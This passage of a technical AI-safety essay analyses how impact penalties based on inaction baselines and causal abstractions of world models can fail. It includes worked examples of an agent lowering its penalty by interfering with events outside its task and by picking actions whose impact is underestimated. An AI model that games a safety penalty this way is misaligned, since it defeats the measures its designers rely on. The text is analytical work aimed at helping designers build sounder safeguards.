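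The result is different if the designer computes the penalty after the action, from the actual state of the rooms, and uses the network only for the baseline. The network then predicts the usual outcome, so if the robot has usually done A, the baseline has rooms 1 to 4 flooded. A matches the baseline and scores 10. B differs in three rooms and scores 0, and doing nothing differs in four and scores −8. The penalty now measures departure from the robot's usual behavior, and it is largest for doing nothing, the only option that does no damage.

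If the robot has usually done B, the same network scores A at 4, B at 6 and inaction at −2. The robot makes the right choice, but only because of its past behavior. Someone who checked the choice without checking the baseline would conclude that the penalty worked.

A predicted baseline can also omit damage that would happen anyway. Suppose a storm is about to flood rooms 5 and 6 whatever repair the robot makes, and the baseline leaves the storm out. The robot has a further option, C, which does the same as B and also closes a storm gate. Closing the gate takes time, so C earns only 5.

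| Option | Reward | Flooded rooms | Score with the storm in the baseline | Score with the storm missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 to 6 | 2 | −2 |
| B | 6 | 1, 5, 6 | 4 | 0 |
| C | 5 | 1 | −1 | 3 |
| Inaction | 0 | 5, 6 | 0 | −4 |

The robot loses four points for the storm under A, B and inaction alike, so their order doesn't change. But C avoids the penalty and becomes the best option. The same error that leads the robot to stop a flood, which people may welcome, would also lead it to stop harmless or useful events. The agents in Krakovna and colleagues' work that took the sushi away from the customer had this kind of baseline, because they were compared with the starting state, which left out a meal that would have happened anyway.

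Damage wrongly omitted from the baseline tends to make the agent's impact look too large, while damage wrongly included tends to hide what the agent did. Naiff and Goel consider overestimates the safer mistake, because an agent that overestimates its impact holds back more than it needs to and mainly loses performance. They are right when the agent can reduce the penalty only by holding back, but in the storm example it can also reduce the penalty by interfering.

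Overestimates can also weaken the penalty indirectly. Lindner and colleagues describe how designers often start with a large penalty scale and reduce it until the agent does its job. If mistaken penalties on harmless actions keep the agent idle, the designers will reduce the scale further, which also lowers the penalty for real damage.

With relative reachability, the dangerous mistake is to underestimate which states the agent could have reached after a no-op. In the ten-state example, losing access to three states gave a penalty of 0.3. The penalty falls to 0 if the model wrongly predicts that those three states would also have been out of reach after a no-op.

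Lack of experience can produce this mistake. Krakovna and colleagues learned their reachability values from experience, starting with every state marked unreachable from every other. If the agent has never visited the baseline state, the table shows only that state as reachable from it, so the estimated loss is close to zero. Their agents explored for 9,000 episodes, at first entirely at random, which probably filled in the entries that mattered. An agent that had only ever done its job competently would still have those entries marked unreachable, and each one would lower the penalty.

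### Errors that cancel

Some mistakes don't change the measured impact because they appear in both the predicted outcome and the predicted baseline. Suppose the network wrongly predicts a leak in room 7 whatever the robot does. The predicted outcome of A has rooms 1 to 4 and room 7 flooded, and the predicted baseline has only room 7 flooded, so A's impact is still four rooms. B's impact is still one room for the same reason.

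The leak would not cancel if it were in room 1. That room would then be flooded in the predicted baseline too, so A would appear to affect three rooms and B none. A and B really do flood room 1, but the comparison would miss this because both predictions already include the flood from the leak. A shared error cancels completely only if the action's effect doesn't depend on what the network got wrong.

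*Counterfactual World Models* derives a precise version of this for its method, which adds the network's predicted difference between the outcomes of two actions to the observed outcome. The mean squared error equals the variance of the action's true effect across hidden disturbances plus the squared error in the predicted difference. If both predictions are off by the same amount, their errors cancel. On four simulated physical systems, the method raised the share of variance explained in the true counterfactual outcomes from 38–46% to 86–96%, using the same networks. The derivation assumes that the data cover the actions in question.

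If an impact measure works by subtracting one state from another, this method has a consequence that is easy to miss. Let μ(a) be the network's prediction for the action and μ(no-op) its prediction for the no-op. The corrected baseline is s + μ(no-op) − μ(a), and subtracting it from the observed state s leaves

μ(a) − μ(no-op).

The observation has dropped out, so the estimated impact is the difference between two predictions. If the network ignores the action, both predictions are the same and the estimated impact is again zero, even though the designer has looked at what really happened. The error is in the difference itself, so no other term can cancel it.

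Mistakes about how often chance events occur can cancel too. *Look Back* (Kim, Abbasov and colleagues, 2026) studies networks that generate the next state from the current state, the action and a random number. One can infer from the observed outcome which random number would have produced it, then rerun the network with that number and a different action. Kim and colleagues prove that if each outcome corresponds to exactly one random number, and the network is wrong only about how likely the numbers are, the error disappears from the counterfactual. A network that greatly underestimates the frequency of storms could still put the right storm into the baseline, because the storm has already occurred and can be inferred from the outcome.

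They tried this on Chrome Dino, a browser game in which obstacles appear at random whatever the player does. When the network predicted the image for a different action, the obstacles should have stayed the same. The average pixel error in the obstacles was 2.34 with the recovered random numbers, compared with 9.57 for an ordinary world model that drew new ones. This bears on the storm example because the obstacles, like the storm, were coming anyway.

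The guarantee is only that the predictions are exact for some structural model consistent with the environment's probabilities, which may not be the true model. This is enough for Kim and colleagues' method of training a policy, which stays unbiased under any consistent model. But an impact measure may give different answers for two consistent models, as it would for the pair in *WhatIf*, where the second action reproduced the observed outcome in one model and reversed its sign in the other.

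Cancellation also requires using the same model for the outcome and the baseline. If the designer predicts the robot's outcome with the full network but takes the baseline from a small structural model with no variable for storms, the impact measure attributes the effects of every storm to the robot. The same happens if the designer observes the outcome and predicts only the baseline. A structural model with gaps is therefore safer when it predicts both, as long as it omits only things the robot doesn't affect.

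### What an average test score guarantees

A test score is an average over the tested cases, and the impact measure depends on different cases, so a designer cannot infer from a good score alone that d(n, m) is small.

Suppose a tester tries 1,000 interventions on the robot's network, and the structural model disagrees with the network on ten. The mean disagreement is 0.01, so the IIA is 99%. Suppose also that the robot stands idle in 50 of the 1,000 cases and that all ten disagreements are among those 50. For an impact measure that uses only the idle cases, the disagreement rate is then 10 in 50, or 20%.

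The general rule compares how often each case occurs in the two collections. Write p for the tested distribution, q for the queried one, and ℓ for a quantity that is 1 where the models disagree and 0 where they agree. If q is at most w times as dense as p anywhere, then

mean of ℓ under q = mean of (q/p)·ℓ under p ≤ w · e,

where e is the mean disagreement in the test. With e = 0.01 and w = 20 the limit is 0.20, exactly what the idle robot produces. *Compositionality in Time Series* (2025) proves that the relation runs in both directions, so that a factor w protects every possible learner only if the density ratio really is at most w. Someone who knows the average but not where the disagreements lie cannot count on anything better.

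Reinforcement learning researchers use the same ratio. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines a "concentrability coefficient" as the largest ratio, over all state-action pairs, between how often a desired policy produces the pair and how often the dataset contains it. If the robot does nothing 5% of the time in every state, the ratio for a single no-op from those states is 20.

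Ratios multiply along a sequence. If the robot chooses independently at each step, two consecutive no-ops have a ratio of 400 and three have a ratio of 8,000. With e = 0.01, the limit for two no-ops is already 4, which is uninformative because a share can't exceed 1. The ratio for the resulting states may be lower, since other routes can lead to the same place, but it would have to be far lower for the limit to be useful over the long inaction rollouts that impact measures use.

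A few rare cases can break the requirement that the ratio be bounded everywhere. *Optimally tackling covariate shift in RKHS-based nonparametric regression* (2022) also considers a milder requirement, which limits only the average of the squared ratio, V². This allows more kinds of query but gives a weaker bound. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the mean disagreement on the queries is at most V√e, which is about 0.45 when V² = 20 and e = 0.01.

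Neither rule covers queries outside the support of the test data, where p is zero and the ratio is infinite. If a share u of the queries lies there, and the density bound holds for the rest, the mean disagreement is at most

(1 − u) · w · e + u.

With u = 0.3, this gives 0.44. Even a perfect test score (e = 0) leaves a limit of 0.3, because all the untested queries could be wrong.

These are shares of wrong answers, but the size of each error matters too. In a building with ten rooms, one disagreement could involve all ten. A disagreement rate of 0.20 therefore allows an average baseline error of up to two rooms, four times the half-room limit that would guarantee the right choice between A and B. Actual errors may be much smaller, and probably would be if the disagreements were scattered evenly, but the test score alone doesn't show whether they are.

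The accuracy term d(b, n) has the same problem, with the network's average prediction error in place of e. Kim and colleagues prove an upper bound on the error of a learned counterfactual model whose inputs are at most κ times as likely as in its training data. The bound grows with the square root of κ/N, where N is the number of training examples, so κ = 20 requires 20 times as much data as κ = 1 for the same guarantee. It also grows with the number of remaining steps. The proof assumes that the training examples show two actions under the same randomness, and that one of the candidate models is exactly right.

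Long predictions can be poor even in familiar situations. *Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation* (2026) tested a world model on a real robot that pushed a block, using 99 episodes kept out of training. When the model was given the actions the robot had actually taken, the error in its predicted reward rose from 7% of the reward's spread within an episode at one step ahead to 43% at seven steps. An inaction rollout would require predictions about actions the robot had avoided, often over many more than seven steps.

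### Choosing among many actions

The limits described so far apply to a fixed set of queries. But an agent that minimises an impact penalty chooses its actions partly by their estimated impact, so it is more likely to choose actions whose impact the model underestimates.

In the building example without the storm, suppose there are 100 versions of A. Each earns 10 and floods four rooms, so each has a true score of 2. The errors in their impact estimates are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of half a room, while the estimate for B is exact. A version of A beats B if the model underestimates that version's impact by more than one room, or two standard deviations. Any single version has a 2.3% chance of beating B, and the chance that at least one of the 100 does is 90%.

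The largest of 100 independent standard normal errors averages about 2.5. The most attractive version of A therefore appears to flood about 1.25 rooms fewer than it does, and its estimated score is about 4.5. This bias comes from picking the version that looks best. The estimates are correct on average, so a test on randomly chosen versions would find no bias.

Statisticians call this the winner's curse or the optimizer's curse. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) credits the second name to Smith and Winkler and derives the bias from Jensen's inequality. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) warns that an optimiser can exploit prediction errors even when the model is highly accurate on its training data. It proposes policies that give up some predicted value for stronger statistical evidence that they improve on current practice.

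The size of the curse depends on what the winner's estimate is compared with. *Valuing Winners* (2026) distinguishes the gap between that estimate and the best true value from the gap between that estimate and the winner's own true value. The estimate for the best version of A is 0.5 points above the true value of B, the truly best option, but 2.5 points above A's own true value. The second gap matters more for safety because it corresponds to damage that people did not expect.

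This example is severe because it assumes the errors are independent. If all 100 versions shared one error, the chance of a wrong choice would go back to 2.3%. A mistake about the baseline is partly shared, because every action available in a given state has the same stepwise baseline. The mistake can still affect some actions more than others, as the false flood in room 2 showed, but the agent can't search through 100 independent baselines at a single moment.

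Over many steps, an error about inaction can change which policy has the lowest penalty, because the baseline varies from state to state and an agent that plans ahead chooses which states to enter. If the model wrongly predicts disaster after a no-op in some states, damage done there adds little to the penalty, and a policy that enters those states before doing damage will have a lower penalty. More of the queries then come from states where the model is wrong, so the ratio w that a designer worked out for the old behaviour no longer applies. Keeping the new policy close to the old one would limit this shift, but it would also limit what the agent can learn to do.

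### The nearest experiments

Nobody appears to have tested the whole chain from network to impact penalty, but two recent papers use simplified causal models for related purposes, without penalising impact. *Using causal abstractions to accelerate decision-making in complex bandit problems* (2025) applies them to repeated choices among options, and measures abstraction error as the difference between intervening before and after the translation. *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) makes small random changes to an agent's actions and fits a reduced model that explains their effect on its reward.

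*Outcome-Aware Agents* (Madapathi, 2026) comes closest. Its planner simulates each possible action for three steps, rejects those predicted to push a safety variable over a threshold, and does nothing if none remain. The planner has no inaction baseline, and Madapathi trained the structural models directly instead of extracting them from a network. But the seven test environments were artificial systems with known equations, so the true consequences of every action were available.

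One planner assumed that actions change nothing, much like the network in the flooding example that ignores the action. It chose unsafe actions in 27% to 39% of cases, depending on the system. A planner with the true equations did so in 3.7% to 16%. Madapathi used these two planners as the ends of a scale, with the one that had the true equations at 0 and the one that predicted no effect at 1. On the five systems with ten variables, a structural model built on the observed variables scored 0.25.

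A version that had to learn its own internal variables scored 0.68, although its error in predicting the next step was almost the same (0.033 compared with 0.030). When Madapathi imposed an action and ran the models for three steps, this version's error was 0.032, compared with 0.009. Training had not matched each internal variable to the observed variable that an action was supposed to set, so the interventions changed the wrong internal variables. In an impact measure, this mismatch would be a faulty alignment map, and it was barely visible in the one-step error.

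An earlier version of the same study reported 36 times fewer safety violations with the structural model than with a rival network, but Madapathi has withdrawn that claim. The structural model had learned no connections between variables in any run. It did well because every action in the test directly set either the safety variable or the goal variable, so the planner never needed to predict an indirect effect.

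## The view that an abstraction is valid only where it was tested

A good test score gives little support for using a structural model in an impact measure unless someone knows how the queried cases relate to the tested ones. One strict response is to treat the model as established only for the kind of case tested. On this view, a high interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) on a robot's recorded scenes is evidence about recorded scenes, but gives a designer no grounds yet for using the model to predict what would happen if the robot did nothing. The research behind this view concerns digit classifiers and language models. It does not discuss impact measures, so applying the view to them is an inference.

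### A score describes a population of tests

Asiaee puts the case in statistical terms. The tester chooses an input distribution D, which supplies the network's inputs, and an intervention distribution Π, which determines what to replace in the internal state and with what values. Each test gives a number Z between 0 and 1 for how far the network and the structural model disagree. Fidelity is then

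F = 1 − E[Z], with inputs drawn from D and interventions from Π.

If Z is 1 when the outputs differ and 0 when they match, F is the IIA over the whole population of tests, and a reported score estimates F from a sample. D and Π are part of the claim, so a claim with a different D or Π needs its own evidence.

An experiment on handwritten digits shows how much this can matter. Asiaee trained a network to classify digits with over 98% accuracy and built smaller versions of it, which kept only some of the 512 units in its second hidden layer. Variance-based pruning keeps the units whose activity varies most between training images. A method called soft interventions merges units through learned formulas instead of deleting them. For each test, Asiaee drew two images and went through the retained units one by one, replacing each unit's value with its value on the other image with probability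 p. The score is the share of tests in which the full and the reduced network then predicted the same digit. These are the results with 256 units kept:

| Method | Fidelity at p = 0.1 | Fidelity at p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Variance-based pruning | 0.990 | 0.689 |
| Soft interventions | 0.984 | 0.559 |
| Random pruning | 0.954 | 0.521 |

Both columns use the same networks and draw images from the same source. Only the swap probability differs, so a typical test replaces about 26 units in the first column and 128 in the second. Someone who saw only the first column might well trust the reduced network in general.

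The drop also shows that being within the support of the test data can mean little. At p = 0.1, every combination of swaps has some chance of occurring, so no test in the second column is outside the support of the first. But any particular swap of 128 units is about 10⁵⁷ times as likely at p = 0.5 as at p = 0.1, so multiplying the test error by that ratio gives no useful limit on the error elsewhere.

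Under strong interventions, the result also depended on how Asiaee scored disagreement. In a further comparison at p = 0.5, fidelity was 0.674 when the score counted different predicted digits and 0.578 when it compared the networks' full probability distributions, a gap that sampling error could not explain. At p = 0.2 and below, Asiaee detected no difference between the scores.

The reduced networks have no named variables such as "contact", and a hand-written structural model might do better or worse. The experiment shows that the same abstraction can get both a near-perfect score and a poor one, but it doesn't show how large the drop would be for a robot's world model.

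### What more testing can establish

Researchers often watch a score while the tests are running and stop when it looks good. An ordinary 95% confidence interval is then too optimistic, because it assumes the number of tests was fixed in advance. Asiaee instead proposes a confidence sequence, which gives an interval after every test. There is at least a 95% chance that all of these intervals contain the true value, so the result stays valid whenever the tester stops.

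The more efficient of Asiaee's two constructions uses imaginary bets. For every candidate value m of the average disagreement, a gambler starts with one unit of money and bets that m is wrong. Each test multiplies the gambler's money by

1 + λ(Z − m),

where the gambler chooses the stake λ before seeing the result Z. If m is the true average, the bets are fair, and the chance that the money ever reaches 20 units is at most 1 in 20. The tester therefore rejects every m whose gambler has reached 20, and the remaining values form the interval. When the results vary little, gamblers who bet against wrong values get rich quickly. For variance-based pruning at p = 0.1, 64 tests were enough to certify a fidelity of at least 0.90, compared with 1,141 under a simpler method that ignores how much the results vary. At p = 0.5, none of the reduced networks reached that threshold.

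The tester may also look for failures by choosing interventions that seem likely to cause them. To keep the estimate accurate for the declared population, the tester multiplies each result by Π(I)/q(I), where Π(I) is the declared probability of intervention I and q(I) is the probability with which the tester chose it. An intervention with a declared probability of zero therefore gets a weight of zero, however badly the structural model fails on it.

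Asiaee states that the method solves a problem of estimation, not identification. It limits the error that comes from running a finite number of tests, but it doesn't show that the chosen score captures what a mechanism is or that the structural model has the right causal structure. More tests on recorded scenes would narrow the interval for those scenes but add no information about inaction.

This view implies that designers should declare the distribution on which they need the abstraction to hold. They may be able to test fidelity on that distribution even without data, because a neural network returns a prediction for any state and action. The robot's designer could include leaning blocks and no-ops in D and compare the structural model with the network there. But the designer would have to know in advance which states the impact measure will evaluate, and a close match would not show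 that the network is accurate in those states.

### A perfect score for the wrong model

An average can conceal a boundary between inputs on which an abstraction holds and inputs on which it fails. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (by Li Puyin, Tan and colleagues) gives a method for finding such boundaries and tries it first on a small logic problem. The researchers trained GPT-2 small, an early language model, to evaluate a formula about six symbols. Let o1 and o2 be the statements that the symbols in two particular pairs differ, and o3 the statement that the symbols in a third pair match. The correct answer is

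(o1 and o2) or o3.

The network was right 99.7% of the time. The researchers began with a deliberately oversimplified structural model, whose only variable was the final answer, and searched for that variable inside the network. One location gave an IIA of about 0.78.

To locate the failures, the method compares inputs in pairs. Two inputs are interchange-consistent if swaps in both directions give the outputs that the structural model predicts. In a graph of these results, each point is an input and a line joins every two inputs that are consistent. If every pair in a group is connected, the abstraction is exactly faithful on that group. Finding the largest such group is too slow for big graphs, so the method searches step by step for large groups in which at least 98% of the pairs are connected.

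The search split the inputs into two groups according to whether "o1 and o2" was true or false. It did so because the location tracked only o3. When "o1 and o2" is false, the formula reduces to o3, so a location that holds o3 appears to hold the final answer.

We can check this explanation against the score. If the location holds exactly o3, a swap brings in the source's o3 but keeps the base's value of "o1 and o2". In the structural model, the swap brings in the source's whole answer.

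| "o1 and o2" in the base | "o1 and o2" in the source | Network's output after the swap | Structural model's output | Do they agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False | False | Source's o3 | Source's o3 | Always |
| True | True | True | True | Always |
| True | False | True | Source's o3 | Only if the source's o3 is true |
| False | True | Source's o3 | True | Only if the source's o3 is true |

In the training data, each of the three statements was true half the time. If they are independent, "o1 and o2" is true for a quarter of inputs, and base and source differ on it in 3/8 of pairs. Half of those swaps fail, so the IIA would be 13/16 (about 0.81), close to the measured 0.78.

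Now suppose the tester's data contain only inputs for which "o1 and o2" is false. Only the first row of the table can occur, so the IIA is 100%, and the tester wrongly concludes that the location holds the network's final answer. No test on such data could reveal the mistake.

The robot with the leaning block could produce this kind of data. Let o1 mean that the red block is leaning, o2 that the robot does nothing, and o3 that the robot pushes the block off. The block falls if (o1 and o2) or o3. Because the robot always steadies a leaning block, "o1 and o2" is false in every recorded scene, and a structural model in which the block falls only when pushed could pass every test. For a no-op, the model would predict that a leaning block stays up. An impact measure that used this prediction as its baseline would penalize the robot for a fall that would have happened anyway.

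In the logic problem, the researchers repaired the structural model by making "o1 and o2" a variable of its own, and they found a location that matched it almost perfectly. Repeating the analysis at an earlier location then separated o1 from o2. The result was the formula as written above rather than "(o1 or o3) and (o2 or o3)", which gives the same answer on every input. The failures helped them find the missing variable, but they could see those failures only because their data included inputs on which "o1 and o2" was true.

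### Boundaries in larger networks

The same method found boundaries in two larger language models. The first experiment gave Gemma-2-2B-Instruct a list of ten statements, each saying that a person fills a container with a liquid, and then asked who filled one of the containers. In the structural model, the network finds the answer by the statement's position in the list. This account worked well when the question concerned one of the first three statements or the last, and poorly for the six in between. Overall, only 24% of the input pairs were interchange-consistent.

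The network answered more than 98% of the questions correctly, so its behavior gave little sign that the positional account failed in the middle of the list. A test set with questions only about the first few statements would have supported that account. Similarly, a world model could predict well both when its robot acts and when the robot stands idle, while a structural model describes only how it makes predictions when the robot acts.

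The second experiment was a search for the part of Llama-3.1-8B's internal state that encodes the language spoken in a city. The alignment had an IIA of only 14.3% on new examples. But the method found two groups, English-speaking and Spanish-speaking cities, with an IIA of about 98% in each.

Those two high scores are weaker evidence than they look. If the base and source cities are both English-speaking, the correct answer is "English" before and after the swap, so a swap that transfers nothing will pass. The second row of the logic table has the same weakness, because every answer in it is True. A high score within a region is weak evidence unless the correct answers vary within that region. For a world model, scenes in which nothing moves would be a poor test set, because a structural model that always predicts "no change" would score perfectly on them.

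The researchers also trained classifiers to tell which group a new input belongs to. For the list of statements, a classifier that used features of the network's internal state picked out inputs on which the positional account had an IIA of 98%. Such a classifier might help a designer recognize queries that the structural model can't answer, but the new inputs came from the same distribution as the old ones, and the classifier may fail on an unfamiliar query just as the structural model does. The paper also notes that its structural models were simple and mostly had one variable. Large faithful regions may be harder to find when many variables interact.

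### What the definitions cover

The limit to familiar cases is partly built into the theory. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (Lorenz and Tull, 2026) defines constructive abstraction as requiring the structural model to agree with the detailed system however one sets the parts of that system that correspond to the model's variables. Lorenz and Tull show that interchange abstraction is the same condition restricted to settings that the detailed system itself produces on some input. They give a practical reason for the restriction, which is that testers may be unable to check arbitrary settings.

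In one example of constructive abstraction, 99 people vote on a petition after seeing two advertisements. The abstract model replaces the individual votes with the totals of three groups of 33, and the final count with whether the petition passes. This works for any pattern of votes, because only the totals affect the result.

Suppose we change the example so that two voters in the same group, Ann and Bob, vote alike on every possible input, and the counting machine loses a vote whenever they disagree. Constructive abstraction now fails, because it must also hold for vote patterns in which Ann and Bob disagree. Interchange abstraction still holds, because a swap copies the votes of a whole group from a real run, and in every real run the two agree. If they belonged to different groups, a swap could take Ann's vote from one run and Bob's from another, which might reveal the fault.

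However, interchange abstraction covers every possible input. The robot's network can accept a leaning block with a no-op as input, so the definition applies to that case even if no recorded scene contains it.

### Why a free choice of map makes the test empty

A theorem from Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, gives the strict view its strongest formal support. It concerns the choice of alignment map. If the map may be any reversible function of each layer's state, then every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that solves it, in a sense that considers only values that inputs can produce. The theorem has five assumptions:

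- The possible inputs can be listed one after another, as sentences and digital images can.
- No layer gives two different inputs the same internal state.
- At every layer, each possible output has some internal state that leads to it.
- The algorithm's variables fit into the network's layers in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

The proof constructs the map layer by layer. Because the internal state identifies the input, a sufficiently complicated map can compute the value each variable of the algorithm should have and give that value its own coordinate. After a swap, the map can convert the new combination of values into an internal state that leads to the output the algorithm requires, since some such state exists. The algorithm's structure therefore comes from the map, and the network supplies little more than distinguishable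 states and reachable outputs. In the logic problem, with no restriction on the map, either of the two equivalent formulas would match the network perfectly.

The consequence for inaction is worse, because the theorem lets us treat the recorded scenes as the only inputs. An algorithm then has to match the network only on those scenes and can predict anything elsewhere. If the network has a simple output such as "falls" or "stays", two structural models could both get a perfect score with suitable maps, even though one predicts that an unsupported leaning block falls and the other predicts that it stays up.

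The theorem guarantees that such maps exist but not that anyone can find them, so Sutter and colleagues trained flexible reversible maps on a language task. In the task, a sentence mentions two people, one gives something to the other, and the model has to name the recipient. The maps reached an IIA of 100% on language models with random weights, which cannot do the task. A model with 410 million parameters learned the task only around training step 3,000, but the most complex maps gave near-perfect scores at every stage, including before training.

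When the test sentences used names that had not appeared in the map's training data, the IIA was low. The maps had apparently learned particular names rather than the structure of the sentences. In another task, the flexible maps failed to fit one of three algorithms, scoring around 50% on it throughout. Further experiments suggested that a more powerful map was needed.

### Restricting the map

The usual reply is to allow only simple maps. Sutter and colleagues agree that the triviality disappears if the maps must be linear, like the rotations used in distributed alignment search. A rotation is much less able to supply an algorithm that the network lacks. In the experiment on naming the recipient, linear maps scored nearly perfectly only once the model was fully trained.

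The restriction is hard to justify. A network computes non-linear functions and may not store every variable linearly. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, report no known case of a non-linearly stored causal variable in a large pretrained language model. But they also describe small recurrent networks, trained to repeat sequences, that clearly stored symbols non-linearly. Many world models are also recurrent, so the evidence from language models may not apply to them.

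Linear maps make it harder to impose an arbitrary algorithm on a network, but they don't solve the problem of untested regions either. The misleading location in the logic problem came from a linear search over a single dimension, and it would still have scored perfectly on data in which "o1 and o2" was always false.

Geiger and colleagues respond to the theorem differently, accepting that even a very strange map can show that a network implements an algorithm, since an experimenter can use the map to control the network in every way the algorithm describes. But such a map may lack explanatory value, because a good explanation should also help predict what the network does in new circumstances. They acknowledge that a variable might exist only on the narrow set of inputs researchers used to find it, and that this worry grows with more powerful search methods.

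They compare the problem to testing a child who can tell whether two shapes are the same and whether two faces have the same expression. A child with a general notion of sameness should also be able to tell whether two arrows both point up or both point down. A child who knows up from down but fails with the arrows had, at best, a notion of sameness for a limited range of things. The original test could not have revealed this because it contained no arrows.

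Geiger and colleagues think a structural model can extend to a new input if the network handles that input with the same internal variables as the old ones. They expect this to be more likely when the alignment picks out variables the network itself uses, and less likely when it depends on an elaborate translation. They offer no general test for telling these cases apart, and think the right restriction on maps may vary between kinds of system and task. For the robot, extending the model would depend on whether its network uses the same variables for a leaning block that nobody steadies as for the blocks in its recorded scenes.

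## The view that a correctly identified mechanism carries over to unseen cases

On a more hopeful view of unfamiliar inputs, causal mechanisms tend to stay the same when their inputs change, so a block without support falls whether or not any dataset includes the fall. A structural model with the right mechanisms should therefore correctly predict what would happen if the robot did nothing, even in situations where the robot has never stood idle.

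### Why mechanisms might carry over

*From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022) explains the idea with data on the altitude and average temperature of weather stations. Austria and Switzerland may have different numbers of stations at each altitude, but altitude should affect temperature in much the same way in both, because the physics is the same.

Suppose 20% of valley stations and 80% of mountain stations count as cold. In a country with a quarter of its stations on mountains, the chance that a cold station is on a mountain is

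(0.25 × 0.8) / (0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.2) = 0.57.

In a country where three quarters of the stations are on mountains, the chance is 0.92. A model that predicts temperature from altitude works in both countries, but one that infers altitude from temperature works only in the country whose data it was fitted to, even though it fits that data just as well.

The general claim is the principle of independent causal mechanisms, which holds that changing one mechanism does not change the others and that knowing one provides no information about the others. A variable's mechanism is its probability distribution given its direct causes. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (2021) credits the computer scientist Judea Pearl with a detailed argument that a mechanism stays invariant when outside influences act on other mechanisms.

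The robot's behaviour policy is one mechanism, which produces its actions, and the physics of the blocks is another. Asking what would happen if the robot did nothing means replacing only the policy. Someone with the correct physical equations can set the action to a no-op and solve the rest as before. A network that ignores the action, like the one in the flooding example, has mixed the policy into its model of the physics.

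*Causality for Machine Learning* (2019) gives virtual reality as an extreme case in which the principle fails. What is in a room normally doesn't depend on where the viewer looks, but a virtual-reality headset redraws the scene whenever the wearer's head moves. People could cause a similar failure for an impact measure. If they notice that the robot has stopped working and start steadying the blocks themselves, what happens to the blocks depends on the robot's policy.

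Even where the principle holds, the mechanism has to be identifiable from the data. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* describes two genes whose activity correlates equally strongly with a trait. One gene causes the trait, while the other only shares a cause with it. Switching off the first gene weakens the trait and switching off the second doesn't affect it, but records of ordinary gene activity aren't enough to tell which is which.

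A stable mechanism also does not guarantee that a model of it is accurate everywhere. The physics is the same at 4,000 meters as at 1,000, but a curve fitted only to stations below 2,000 meters may be wrong at 4,000.

### What a robust agent must have learned

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, give a reason to expect capable agents to have the right mechanisms. Their theorem concerns an agent that makes one decision to maximize a utility. The agent's regret is how far its expected utility falls short of the best possible policy's. The environment may change through interventions that alter one variable's value without regard to the others, such as moving an object or fixing a quantity at some level, or through random mixtures of such interventions. The agent learns which change has occurred but gets no further training.

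If the agent's regret is at most δ under all such changes, one can reconstruct an approximate causal model from its policies. The reconstruction covers the variables that influence its utility, and for each of them

|P′(v | causes of v) − P(v | causes of v)| ≤ γ(δ),

where P is the true probability and P′ the reconstructed one. The error limit γ(δ) is zero for an optimal agent and grows in proportion to δ when δ is small. Weak causal links may be missing from the reconstruction if δ is above zero. The theorem holds for almost all environments in which the best policy depends on how the environment behaves.

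An example adapted from Ceriscioli and Mohan's *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents* (2025) shows how behavior can reveal a probability. Suppose an agent earns a point for correctly betting whether a leaning block will fall, and the block falls with probability 0.7. The agent bets that it will. We then tell the agent that someone will glue the block in place with probability 1 − q. The chance of a fall is now 0.7q, so the best bet changes when q drops below 5/7. An observer who sees the agent switch at that point can calculate the original probability as 1/(2q), or 0.7, without watching any blocks. An agent that switched at a very different point would earn fewer points on average than it could for some values of q, so an agent with low regret must act on roughly the right probability.

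The Alignment Forum post *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* extends the argument to everything upstream of the agent's utility. The agent needs to know how the direct causes of its utility work, then how the causes of those causes work, and so on.

The theorem's main limitation for an impact measure is its premise that the agent does well under every intervention of this kind on every variable in the environment. A robot that has only done its usual job has not shown that it meets this premise. Richens and Everitt also point out that an agent can't learn a causal model that its training data fail to identify. If nothing in the robot's data or design establishes what happens to a leaning block after a no-op, the theorem gives a reason to doubt the robot's robustness.

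The theorem is also hard to apply to side effects, because it covers only variables that influence the agent's utility. It leaves out a vase that makes no difference to the task reward, and designers want impact measures to protect things like that vase. Adding the impact penalty to the utility would make the theorem cover the vase. But the designer would then have to show that the agent keeps the combined reward high under all the relevant changes, which is no easier than checking the agent's predictions about the vase.

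Richens and Everitt's original theorem also excludes tasks in which the agent's decision affects its utility by changing the environment, as a robot's actions normally do. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, prove a version for such tasks and identify conditions under which one robust agent is enough to recover the full causal model. The algorithm in their shorter paper needs optimal policies, and it doesn't recover the mechanisms of variables that the action affects directly. For the robot, those would include contact and the position of a pushed block, which a one-step inaction baseline has to predict first. The agent's planning horizon also matters, because *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that an optimal myopic agent, which ignores the later consequences of its actions, doesn't need to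 learn how one state leads to the next.

If the robot does meet every condition, its policies contain the same information as a causal model, but the theorem doesn't show where or in what form the network stores it. Richens and Everitt reconstruct the model by observing the agent's choices under many interventions, without looking at its activations. An alignment map could miss the correct model and find a cruder one that happens to fit the recorded scenes, like the map for the logic problem that tracked o3 but appeared to track the final answer. The theorem therefore supports the claim that a robust agent has a good causal model, but it doesn't support any particular readout of the network. It also suggests that researchers could obtain the structural model from the agent's choices, without an alignment map.

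### New combinations of familiar inputs

Nam, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *AnyGoal*, start from the data instead of the agent's robustness. They ask when a world model can make correct predictions for a combination of state and action that never occurred in training, even though each part did.

Consider a robot on a rail beside a conveyor belt that carries a dish. Let p be the robot's position and b the dish's position. The action a is 1 if the robot moves forward and 0 if it does nothing. The rules are

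p′ = p + a and b′ = b + 1.

The robot stands still while the dish is at positions 1 to 4 and moves while the dish is at positions 5 to 8, so the data never contain a no-op with the dish at position 7. But the robot's rule depends only on p and a, and the dish's rule depends only on b. If the data include a no-op at p = 3 with the dish at position 2, and a moving robot with the dish at position 7, a network that has learned both rules will correctly predict that a no-op leads from (3, 7) to (3, 8).

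Nam and colleagues generalize this under four assumptions:

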